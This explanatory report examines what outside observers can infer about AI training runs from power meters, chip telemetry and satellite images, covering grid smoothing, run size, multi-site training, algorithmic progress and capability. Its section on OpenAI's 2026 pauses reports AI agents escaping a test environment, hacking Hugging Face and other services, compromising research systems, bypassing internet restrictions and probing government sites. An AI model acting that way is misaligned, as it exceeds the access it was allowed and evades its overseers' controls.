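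In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used sensors already built into Nvidia chips to record nine measurements, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. They tested nine chip models in groups of up to eight chips. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other jobs as training. These measurements also have to be collected from inside, by the owner or someone with access to the machine. They are useful to a regulator only if the operator cannot alter them, which would require new security features in the hardware.

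These results do not confirm that a meter outside the building would work. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed a single A100's power draw by only about 0.4 percent. The large swings at a training site come from thousands of chips waiting for each other, which a one-chip experiment cannot reproduce. The experiment on a whole facility used no real hardware, and the others measured real chips, but only a few and from up close. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many chips with an external meter but do not yet have the equipment.

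Newer work relies on measurements taken at or near the chip. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* uses power signals to compare training and inference on a single chip, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses current measurements from an H200.

### Reinforcement learning and mixed sites

All of this assumes that training looks like pre-training. Reinforcement learning is also training, but much of it consists of generating outputs, because the model must attempt a task, often many times, before the chips update it. While the model generates these attempts, the chips do the same kind of work as when they answer users.

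Generating text may take less computation than learning from it. Learning from a word takes about three times as much computation as producing it, because the backward calculation takes about twice as much as the forward one. If the model learned once from every word it wrote, generating would account for a quarter of the computation. But a power meter's readings reflect how long the chips spend on each task, and generating is slow because chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. If chips did a tenth as many operations per second while generating as while learning (an invented figure), generating would take about 77 percent of the time. Discarding some of the text without learning from it would raise that share.

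A fast meter would then record long stretches without a regular pattern, because attempts vary in length and the chips do not need to exchange corrections after every word. The updates might still appear as a slower, less regular cycle. Developers can also generate attempts and update the model on separate groups of chips, and the group generating attempts would look much like a serving cluster.

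Reinforcement learning could look like serving on a meter that takes frequent readings, but like pre-training in an hourly record, because the model's attempts at tasks can continue all night while users sleep. A site with a steady daily load and no regular cycle might be doing reinforcement learning or working through a large batch of ordinary inference. The published tests do little to distinguish the two, because Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three forms of ordinary fine-tuning, and Kimpson and colleagues simulated only training with a regular cycle.

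Many sites are also used for more than one purpose. Chips are expensive, so when demand from users drops at night, a company has good reason to give the idle ones to researchers. Cloud companies may rent parts of a site to different customers, and SpaceX and Anthropic already share Colossus 2.

The fast-meter method can still detect training on a cluster that is also serving users. If half of the 100,000 chips in the earlier example were training in step and the rest were serving, the swing would be 15 megawatts instead of 30, still far larger than the random variation. But an overseer may need to know more than whether some training is happening. A site might have permission to fine-tune models or train small ones, and those jobs produce cycles too. Matching a cycle to a particular job and estimating the job's size requires other information. Total energy use helps only a little, because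 different amounts of computing can produce the same power trace, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*.

### How protecting the grid hides the pattern

The swings in power demand that make training visible also cause problems, and companies are working to remove them. Utilities can limit how fast a customer's demand rises or falls and how much it varies from moment to moment. Choukse and colleagues give an example specification that restricts oscillations between 0.1 and 20 cycles per second, a range that fully covers the training cycle.

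They tested three ways to meet such limits. The first is software that gives the chips extra calculations whenever their power use drops. Their version, Firefly, could hold power at the chips' rated maximum and slowed training by less than 5 percent, but it also occupied many ordinary processor cores. The second uses controls built into the chips to limit how quickly power changes and keep it above a minimum. The third puts batteries or other energy storage in the racks to recharge when demand is low and supply power when it is high.

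Some of this is already in use or on sale. Microsoft had to stabilize the load on the utility to run its largest supercomputers, according to its blog post *Power stabilization for AI training datacenters* (BrijeshW, 2025). NVIDIA describes adjustable limits on power changes and minimum power levels for its GB200 chips, which Meta uses in its 150-megawatt data center.

Smoothing makes power draw less useful for identifying training, especially at the sites that matter most to overseers. Larger synchronized training runs cause larger power swings, so there is more reason to smooth them. A small cluster can leave its swings unsmoothed because they barely affect the grid, but a cluster of 100,000 chips may have to smooth its load as a condition of connecting. A meter at the edge of the site would then record a fairly steady load during training, much as it would for a large serving operation.

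The utility's requirements determine how much of the pattern remains. A utility only needs the swings to be small enough for its equipment, and a sensitive meter can detect much smaller ones. If smoothing removed 95 percent of a 30-megawatt swing, the remaining 1.5 megawatts would still be about 15 times the random variation in the earlier example. Kimpson and colleagues did not model storage large enough to flatten the load entirely. They suggest placing a meter between the storage and the chips, where the cycle is still visible, but if the batteries are in the racks, that meter has to go inside the building.

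### What verification proposals expect from power data

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls identifying workloads from power measurements "likely difficult" when the operator is a well-resourced state that wants to avoid detection. The report says it could still be feasible, especially if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code, because they could then record the power use of known jobs and compare later readings with those records. It presents limiting the network connections between groups of chips as more promising, because training across groups requires much more data exchange than answering text requests. Inspectors would need physical access to check that the limits stayed in place.

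*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats power meters as part of one of six largely independent layers of verification, and satellite images only as a supplement. Meters inside data centers would help check whether the computing that an operator declares adds up to the total. Other equipment would rerun samples of the declared work to confirm that it was genuine. According to the paper, this approach could work with existing chips but still has unsolved technical problems, including how to predict a given job's power use accurately.

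That caution is appropriate, since the accuracy figures above mostly apply to operators who do not try to hide their training, and detection is less reliable when they do. But power data can be useful even when the operator is not hostile. A utility's fast meter could support a company's claim that it is training at a site, or give a regulator a reason to ask questions about a supposed serving cluster. Even a likelihood ratio of 5 or 10 would be useful for those purposes.

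*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking only the split between training and inference would not be enough to prevent covert AI development, because so broad a measure gives little information about compliance. One cluster could be training a small model to translate documents while another trains the most capable system its developer has ever built, and the check would not distinguish them.

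## When a training run starts and stops, and how large it is

Even with good evidence that a cluster is training a model, an overseer can't judge whether the run deserves attention without knowing how long it has been going and how much computing it has used. Satellite images can date the building fairly well, but they reveal little about the run inside it.

When people say that a data center has "come online", they may mean any of several dates. Builders finish the hall and its cooling equipment. Technicians install the chips and switch them on. The chips run a first job, which is often a test for faulty parts. Later, the developer starts a particular training run, and that run ends.

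Images show clearly when construction ended and roughly when the chips were switched on, but the start and end of a training run leave much weaker traces. A test job heats a chip as a training run does, and a cluster can go from one run to the next without cooling down. A fast power meter might detect the training cycle when a large pre-training run begins, but it would not show whether the run was new or resuming after a fault. Developers regularly save copies of the model during training, so they can stop a run and later resume it from the last copy, even on other chips.

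A product release gives a latest possible end date for a training run, because a developer has to train a model before releasing it, but the gap between the two can be long. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, according to the techtrenches.dev blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report in which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that some of their unreleased models might never reach the public.

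### Calculating the size of a run

A run's size is its total FLOP, which is the product of four quantities:

run size = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second, performs about 7.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second at 40 percent utilization. A 10-day run (864,000 seconds) therefore comes to about 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a 90-day run on the same chips to about 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

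The building looks the same whether a run lasts two weeks or three months. The cluster would take about 15 days to pass the 10^26 FLOP that Ostrovsky estimates for a recent frontier model, so a two-week run would fall below that amount, while a three-month run would use six times as much. An overseer enforcing a compute threshold would need to know how long a run lasted, which an overhead image cannot show.

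Outside evidence is most useful for estimating the number of chips at a site. The formula uses only the chips working on the run, which may be fewer. Even an outsider who knew exactly how many chips the run used would face a ninefold range of possible run sizes if they knew only that it had lasted between 10 and 90 days. Uncertainty about utilization widens the range. At the 11 percent utilization that The Information reported for xAI, a 90-day run would involve about as much computing as a 25-day run at 40 percent.

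Peak speed also depends on the number format. Developers have long used a 16-bit format for training, in which an H100 is half as fast as in the 8-bit format used to define the H100-equivalent. If the 90-day run used 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of that lower peak, it would total about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

Missing a pause matters less when estimating the size of a long run. If the developer stopped for two weeks in the middle of the 90 days, the chips would work on the run for 76 days and perform about 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a sixth less than an outsider would calculate from the start and end dates. But an overseer whose job was to confirm that the developer had stopped would fail completely by missing those two weeks.

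Reinforcement learning also makes it unclear which computation counts as training. OpenAI now runs automated monitors over the work its most capable models do during reinforcement learning. The company estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the inference being monitored. The monitors run during training but do not themselves change the model, so a regulator could reasonably count their FLOP or leave it out. An outside estimate could not separate that FLOP from the rest.

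### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice in 2026 and later published dates for much of what it did. These pauses are a good test of what outsiders can observe, because an overseer would want to confirm a pause.

The first followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down a software service that its training depended on. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.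 OpenAI did not announce a pause in pre-training.

Even OpenAI's account leaves it unclear when the largest run began. On August 18 the company described the run as "planned", which suggests that it had not started. On September 1, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had "restarted" the run on August 28. Perhaps OpenAI had begun the run, stopped it and still thought of most of it as planned. An outsider would need to know when the run began to calculate its size.

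The second pause was wider. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. The Chinese business newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that the pause applied only to internal work, so ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running. It also reports that OpenAI would not resume the affected run and would start a new one instead. An outside observer can't distinguish a run that has ended for good from one that is waiting to continue.

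The public learned of each step later, sometimes by weeks:

| Event | When it happened | When OpenAI made it public |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | After July 20 | August 18 |
| Restart of the largest reinforcement learning run | August 28 | September 1 |
| Wider pause on the most capable models | September 20 or September 25 | September 25 |
| Training resumes | October 1 | October 23 |

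Every date in the table comes from OpenAI or from reporters relaying its statements. The company published a post and briefed reporters in August, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes. The two-week pause was already over by then. Axios had reported on August 7 that OpenAI was pausing some work on Astra, then unreleased, because of the model's hacking abilities. A White House official said at the time that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The official's wording suggests that the government also heard about the delay from the company.

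Accounts differ on when the September pause began. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided to pause hours after a disclosure on Friday, September 25. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying in October that it had resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on September 20. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI stopped some work at once and widened the pause later. The pause lasted six days by the first account and 11 by the second, and nobody outside the company has published measurements that could settle the question.

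None of OpenAI's posts about the August pause mentions an outsider checking it with images, a power meter or a site visit. The posts also do not name the data centers involved, so someone with a thermal camera would not have known which sites to observe. The outside scrutiny that did take place concerned software. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that they had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Verifying the fixes would not have confirmed when the pause began or ended.

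OpenAI has since resumed releasing models. It postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards, and on November 17 it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use, Exame reports. These releases show that OpenAI finished training some models, but not how much of that training took place before the pauses, between them or after October 1.

### A delay before the start

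At the end of November, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by "at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, and the security protecting its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The essay was a sequel to one from September that called for slower AI development, according to Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

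Outsiders have even less to observe in Anthropic's case than in OpenAI's, because the run had not begun. techtrenches.dev argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and nobody outside will see the day pre-training starts. That is right about physical evidence, but the blog also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the blog accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. The filing makes the delay more credible, but outsiders still cannot check the dates.

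### Why a paused run need not idle its chips

A developer that cannot use its chips for one model can use them for another, so a pause in training may not reduce power use or heat. If a large cluster did shut down for two weeks, hourly meter readings or repeated thermal images would make that easy to notice.

Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) show this happening. On August 7, after early evidence of Astra's hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted the model to more secure research systems. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase made up for about 85 percent of the decline.

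These percentages imply that the total number of chips across all the models fell by only about 2 percent. For a 17.2 percent rise to offset 85 percent of a 59.2 percent fall, the other models must have started with about 2.9 times as many chips as the Astra-class models, which therefore had about a quarter of the total. If power use changed in proportion, a meter reading 100 megawatts before the restrictions would have read about 98 megawatts after them, a smaller change than a hot afternoon can cause in a site's cooling demand.

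The figures come from OpenAI's own records and cover only reinforcement learning. They count how many chips each group of models received, which is only a rough guide to power. But they are direct evidence that a developer can cut work on one model by more than half while keeping nearly all the chips assigned to some work.

OpenAI's other figures are consistent with this. The number of experiments per active experimenter was higher in August 2026 than in any month since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The largest reinforcement learning run was on hold for most of that month.

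The strongest evidence that outside observation can reveal a pause in training comes from the days after July 20, when OpenAI shut down the service that its training relied on. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. If the chips stood idle, a meter at the right site might have recorded a drop in power. OpenAI has not said how much of the computing moved to pre-training or to serving users, so the size of any drop is unknown. The shutdown was also sudden, and a developer that plans a pause has time to line up other work for the chips.

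A drop in power use would be some evidence that a run has paused, although a network failure or maintenance could also cause the drop. Steady power use is weaker evidence that training has continued, because it would also stay steady if the developer moved its chips to other work. Anthropic has likewise continued smaller-scale research during its delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Shutting down a whole site would be much easier to confirm from outside than pausing one run on it.

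### Runs spread over several sites

The calculation so far assumes that a run stays in one place. A developer can also split a run across data centers by giving each site a complete copy of the model and its own share of every batch of data. Chips within a site exchange data constantly, but the sites need to combine their corrections to the model only once per training cycle.

A rough calculation shows why distance does not rule this out. If a model consists of a trillion numbers and each correction takes two bytes, each site has to send about two terabytes per cycle. Over a 20-second cycle, that is 800 gigabits per second, and a single pair of modern optical fibers can carry many times as much. Light takes about 6 milliseconds to travel 700 miles through fiber, a tiny part of the 20 seconds.

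In its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models, Google wrote that it had trained the largest, a frontier model called Gemini Ultra, on chips in multiple data centers. It grouped the chips into pods of 4,096 with fast internal connections, and the network between the sites was fast enough to keep all the pods synchronized. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it was linking a new data center in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, about 700 miles away, so that both could work on the same training jobs. Google's example is better evidence that the method works, because it describes a finished run, while Microsoft was still building its network.

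SpaceX's trouble linking Colossus 1 to campuses more than ten miles away suggests that multi-site training can also go badly. Light covers ten miles of fiber in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the cause was more likely the network equipment or the way SpaceX divided the work than the distance. Because ten miles can be too far for one company while 700 miles is acceptable to another, an outsider cannot tell from a map which sites can share a run.

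Reinforcement learning is easier to divide among sites. The sites where a model attempts tasks mostly send back text and scores, which are much smaller than corrections to a trillion model weights, though they periodically need updated copies of the model. A data center that appears to be serving users could therefore be contributing to a training run whose weights are updated in another state.

As a result, an upper limit on the size of a run has to count all the computing that the developer can connect, not just one site. Three sites like the one in the earlier example, running together for 90 days at the same utilization, would perform about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. An analyst who assumed that the run used only one of them would estimate a third of that. An analyst who assumed that a run used a whole site would overestimate it if the developer used only part of the site.

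Security concerns could make developers less willing to spread a run across several sites. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make their weights harder to steal. If developers isolated each run by keeping it inside one building, the size of that building would be a much better guide to the size of the run. But a developer could also isolate a group of sites behind private links, and the UA.News report does not specify which approach Anthropic uses.

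### Whether a new site predicts a new run

An analyst could object that a useful forecast is still possible, because knowing when a data center is built is nearly as good as knowing when a training run happens. Developers spend billions of dollars on new data centers, and the chips lose value as better ones appear, so a company with a new cluster larger than any it has had before will probably want to train a larger model on it soon. SpaceX, for example, is training Grok 5 at Colossus 2.

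If a training run needs the chips at a particular site, it cannot start before those chips are working. Images of a building without a roof in March are strong evidence that no run was using it then. If a developer's older clusters are all much smaller and it cannot easily combine them, the opening of a large site gives a rough earliest date for its next big step in training.

The date is rough partly because large sites such as Abilene open in stages. A developer can begin a run in the first building and add chips from the others later, or begin at an older site and then move the saved model to the new one. The earliest date therefore depends on how many chips the run needs at the start, which developers rarely publish.

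The opening of a site also does not show how soon a training run will follow. The site's first large job might be serving users, and a run can be delayed for reasons unrelated to construction. Anthropic moved its run from November to January, citing security and alignment, so a forecast based on finished buildings could have been at least six weeks too early. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

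## How capable the resulting model is

An outsider who knew the exact size of a training run would still have to guess what the finished model can do. Researchers measure capability with *benchmarks*, sets of tasks such as fixing software or solving math problems. A model's benchmark score depends on the developer's choices as well as the data center's capacity. The developer decides how much computing to spend on research and development (R&D) instead of serving, and how much of the R&D computing to put into the *final run*, which produces the model it releases. It also chooses the algorithms, the training data and the amount of further training after pre-training.

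### Experiments and final runs

Epoch AI reconstructed OpenAI's 2024 computing bill from press reports about documents the company had shared with investors. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D and $1.8 billion on inference. Epoch AI then estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced from April 2024 through March 2025, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million in total. That is a tenth of the R&D spending and 7 percent of the whole bill. The rest of the R&D spending went to experiments, basic research, unreleased models and generating training data.

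Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the calculation for two Chinese companies that had published their spending before going public. Final runs took 12.3 percent of R&D computing costs at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. Three companies are a small sample, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its Hailuo video models. These are also shares of spending, and because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher. Taken at face value, the figures imply that two companies with the same R&D computing budget could differ by a factor of 2.4 in what they spend on final runs.

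For one part of the OpenAI estimate, Epoch AI used satellite images and another group's estimate to put the cluster that trained GPT-4.5 at between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the low figures gives 86 million chip-hours and multiplying the high ones gives 396 million, so the size of the run is uncertain by a factor of more than four, even with a good idea of where it took place.

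### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI used about 100 times as much training compute for each new generation of GPT as for the previous one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor.

The explanation is *post-training*, the stages that follow pre-training. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for everything after it. They then learned to use reinforcement learning to produce *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pre-training and $2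 million of the new kind. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and more time than it had under pressure from competitors.

GPT-5 was clearly more capable than GPT-4.5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, on which GPT-4.5 gets 2.09 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. The best models across the industry had been gaining about 0.55 points a year, so the gap equals about a year of progress. The paper also gives a formula for converting scores into the length of task a model can handle, measured by how long the task takes people. By that formula, GPT-4.5 could handle tasks of about 23 minutes and GPT-5 tasks of about three hours.

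Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5, but its final training run was smaller. OpenAI's total computing would still rank the two models correctly, because Epoch AI puts the company's R&D computing spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. The experiments behind GPT-5 probably made its total development more expensive than GPT-4.5's. The case is therefore stronger evidence against judging capability by run size than against judging it by total computing capacity. But nobody could have inferred from the growth in OpenAI's data centers that the gain would come from a new training method, or that it would favor tasks such as coding and search.

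### DeepSeek-V3 and later open models

The best-known example of a strong model from a small cluster is DeepSeek's V3. In December 2024, the Chinese developer reported training it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips (DeepSeek, 2024). The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At 700 watts each, the chips would draw 1.4 megawatts, and the rest of the server hardware and the cooling would bring the cluster to perhaps 3 megawatts. That is less than 1 percent of the power of Colossus 1, which has enough chips to complete the same number of chip-hours in about ten hours.

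In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models of that year. A standard estimate of training compute multiplies six FLOP by the number of weights the model uses at a time and the number of word fragments in its training text. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If both estimates are right, DeepSeek matched GPT-4o seven months after its release with between a third and a fifteenth of the training compute.

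DeepSeek put the cost of its final training run at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. If that run took the same share of R&D spending as final runs at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the whole project would have cost $25 million to $58 million. The experiments may also have used chips at other sites.

V3 is an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run it. Models of this kind have stayed fairly close to the best closed ones since then, although the distance depends on who measures it and on what:

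| Measurement | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's combined index, October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI's combined index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI's hacking tests, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture assembly test, September 2026 | About 7 months |

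The two averages come from Epoch AI's original estimate and its May 2026 update. The more recent figures on particular skills are in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. All of these estimates could understate the lag if developers tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

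Because the lag is only several months, an overseer who assumed that only the largest campuses could produce strong models would be wrong fairly soon after each advance. But the measurements do not cover how much computing each open model used, so they do not show that a cluster as small as DeepSeek's would be enough to keep up today.

### How fast the computing requirement falls

The amount of computing needed to reach a given capability falls every year as developers find better methods. Researchers call this *algorithmic progress*, although better training data accounts for part of it. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold, largely because they measure different things.

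The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used results from more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 on how well each predicted standard collections of text. The computing needed for a given level of accuracy halved about every eight months, meaning it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The estimate covers pre-training only, so it leaves out the methods that made GPT-5 possible. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar estimates. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about 4 times a year, and Gundlach and colleagues derived a figure of about 3 from the falling prices of open models.

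In a 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues estimated about 6. They first measured how much computing alone raises the capability score, using families of Meta's Llama models whose members share the same methods and data but use different amounts of computing. They then subtracted that effect from the scores of the best models over time and attributed the rest to better methods and data. Their estimate ranged from 1 (no progress) to 50, depending on which Llama family they used.

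The highest estimates measure *catch-up*, the fall in the computing needed to match something another developer has already achieved. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated this fall at a series of capability levels. For each level, it fitted a line to the training compute of the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

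Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier, because followers know what is possible and can use the leader's model. In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. An estimate of MiniMax's clusters would not include any of the computing that Anthropic used to develop Claude.

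The differences between these rates become very large over two years. The last column below shows how many H100-equivalents could train a matching model two years later if the original needed 100,000, assuming the same run length and utilization.

| Yearly fall | What it measures | Fall over two years | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 9 times | 11,000 |
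| 6 times | Best models' benchmark scores, with the effect of computing removed | 36 times | 2,800 |
| 16 times | Catch-up, median across levels | 256 times | 390 |
| 60 times | Catch-up, weighted average | 3,600 times | 28 |

Twenty-eight chips would fit in four ordinary AI servers. That result is questionable because the rates for individual capability levels ranged from about 2 to almost 30,000 times a year. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that the high figures depended on Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, which used a lot of computation inefficiently and were therefore easy to match with less. The author recalculated without them, and the average fell to 44 times a year while the median stayed at 16. A harder objection to answer is that reasoning models do more computation each time someone uses them, so some of the computation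 apparently saved in training may have moved to inference.

MIRI forecasts that the computing needed to match an existing capability will fall about 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates about 10-fold for training as a whole, with a range of 2 to 50, but says this estimate might change from day to day. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that even at a 3-fold rate, monitoring has to start with a large share of the world's computing or expand over time, because smaller and smaller clusters can reach a given capability.

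Outsiders can't observe the improvements themselves, and many take very little hardware to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pre-training innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3. Developers could have produced half of them with no more than eight H100s, which fit in a single server. Aerial observation can't reveal better data either. Epoch AI thinks better data accounts for much of the measured progress, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it.

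### Why more computing still predicts better models

Capacity still has a lot to do with capability. Across the industry, more computing has gone with more capable models for over a decade. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, the source of the lowest rate above, found that growth in computing contributed more to progress between 2012 and 2023 than better algorithms did. On the later capability score, models improve by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in training compute.

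Computing and algorithms also reinforce each other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the *transformer*, the design behind current language models, with an older design at several scales. Epoch AI's account of the experiments puts the transformer's advantage at 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Developers who can train the largest models benefit most from improvements of this kind. The exact figures at frontier scale are speculative, because the experiments were tiny by current standards and the paper extends the trend by another five powers of ten. But whatever those figures are, most R&D computing goes to experiments, and a developer with more chips can run more of them. Developers with more capacity can therefore more easily make some of the choices that seem to separate capacity from capability.

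The objection holds on average. In the Llama families, a tenfold larger run adds about 0.39 points to the capability score, other things being equal. Suppose that everything apart from computing shifts the gap between two developers' models with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a figure invented for illustration. The developer with the larger run would then have the better model about 90 percent of the time if its run were ten times as large, and about 65 percent of the time if it were only twice as large.

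Training compute varies much less among the leading developers than across the whole industry, so it is a weaker guide to how capable their models are relative to each other. Epoch AI observed in September 2025 that most of the best models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times the training compute of GPT-4. Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing fivefold every year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was one of the models that used well over three times GPT-4's compute, but it did not clearly beat competitors' best models.

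### Two developers with equal campuses

Suppose two developers, A and B, each own a campus with 100,000 H100s and identical buildings, substations and chillers. Each campus can perform about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP in a year in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization. Both developers use three quarters of that compute for R&D, roughly OpenAI's proportion in 2024.

Developer A puts 10 percent of its R&D computing into the final training run, close to OpenAI's share, and the rest into experiments. Developer B puts 22.5 percent into its final run, close to MiniMax's share. A's run uses about 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP and B's about 2.1 × 10^26. If their methods and data are equally good, B's model scores about 0.14 points higher. If A's extra experiments have put it six months ahead, at the middle rate of progress of 6 times a year, the two models score about the same. If A is a full year ahead, its model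 scores about 0.16 points higher than B's, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier o3.

Two campuses could look the same from outside whether A is ahead, B is ahead, or they are tied. The extreme cases differ by 0.3 points, more than six months of progress at the frontier. The example also assumes that each developer uses its campus only for its own work, but SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to both Google and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

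Two models with the same overall score could also differ greatly in particular skills. Ho and colleagues used their score to predict how each model would do on individual benchmarks, then compared the predictions with the actual results. Several of Anthropic's models did better than predicted at fixing software and worse on a benchmark that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The researchers call this weak evidence that the companies optimize for different things. An overseer worried about hacking would care much more about the software result than about the average, but could not infer it from seeing that two companies had equal campuses.

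### What only testing can show

To learn whether a model can do a particular task, someone has to test it on that task. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes how AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used 41 security flaws from the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and measured how far the model got toward a working attack on each. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, but could not complete the hardest levels and finished far behind the leading American models. An observer who estimated Moonshot's computing might have predicted that its model would trail, but not which stages of an attack it would fail to complete.

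Test results are also uncertain. A model's score can change with the wording of the instructions, the software tools it has and how much computation the tester allows. A model may do well on a familiar benchmark and worse on real work. Repeating a test under different conditions can reduce these problems.

Testing also requires access. Anyone with enough hardware can test an open-weight model, and outsiders can test a closed one through the developer's service, within the limits the developer sets. They cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer lets them, and some of the most capable models remain unreleased for months.

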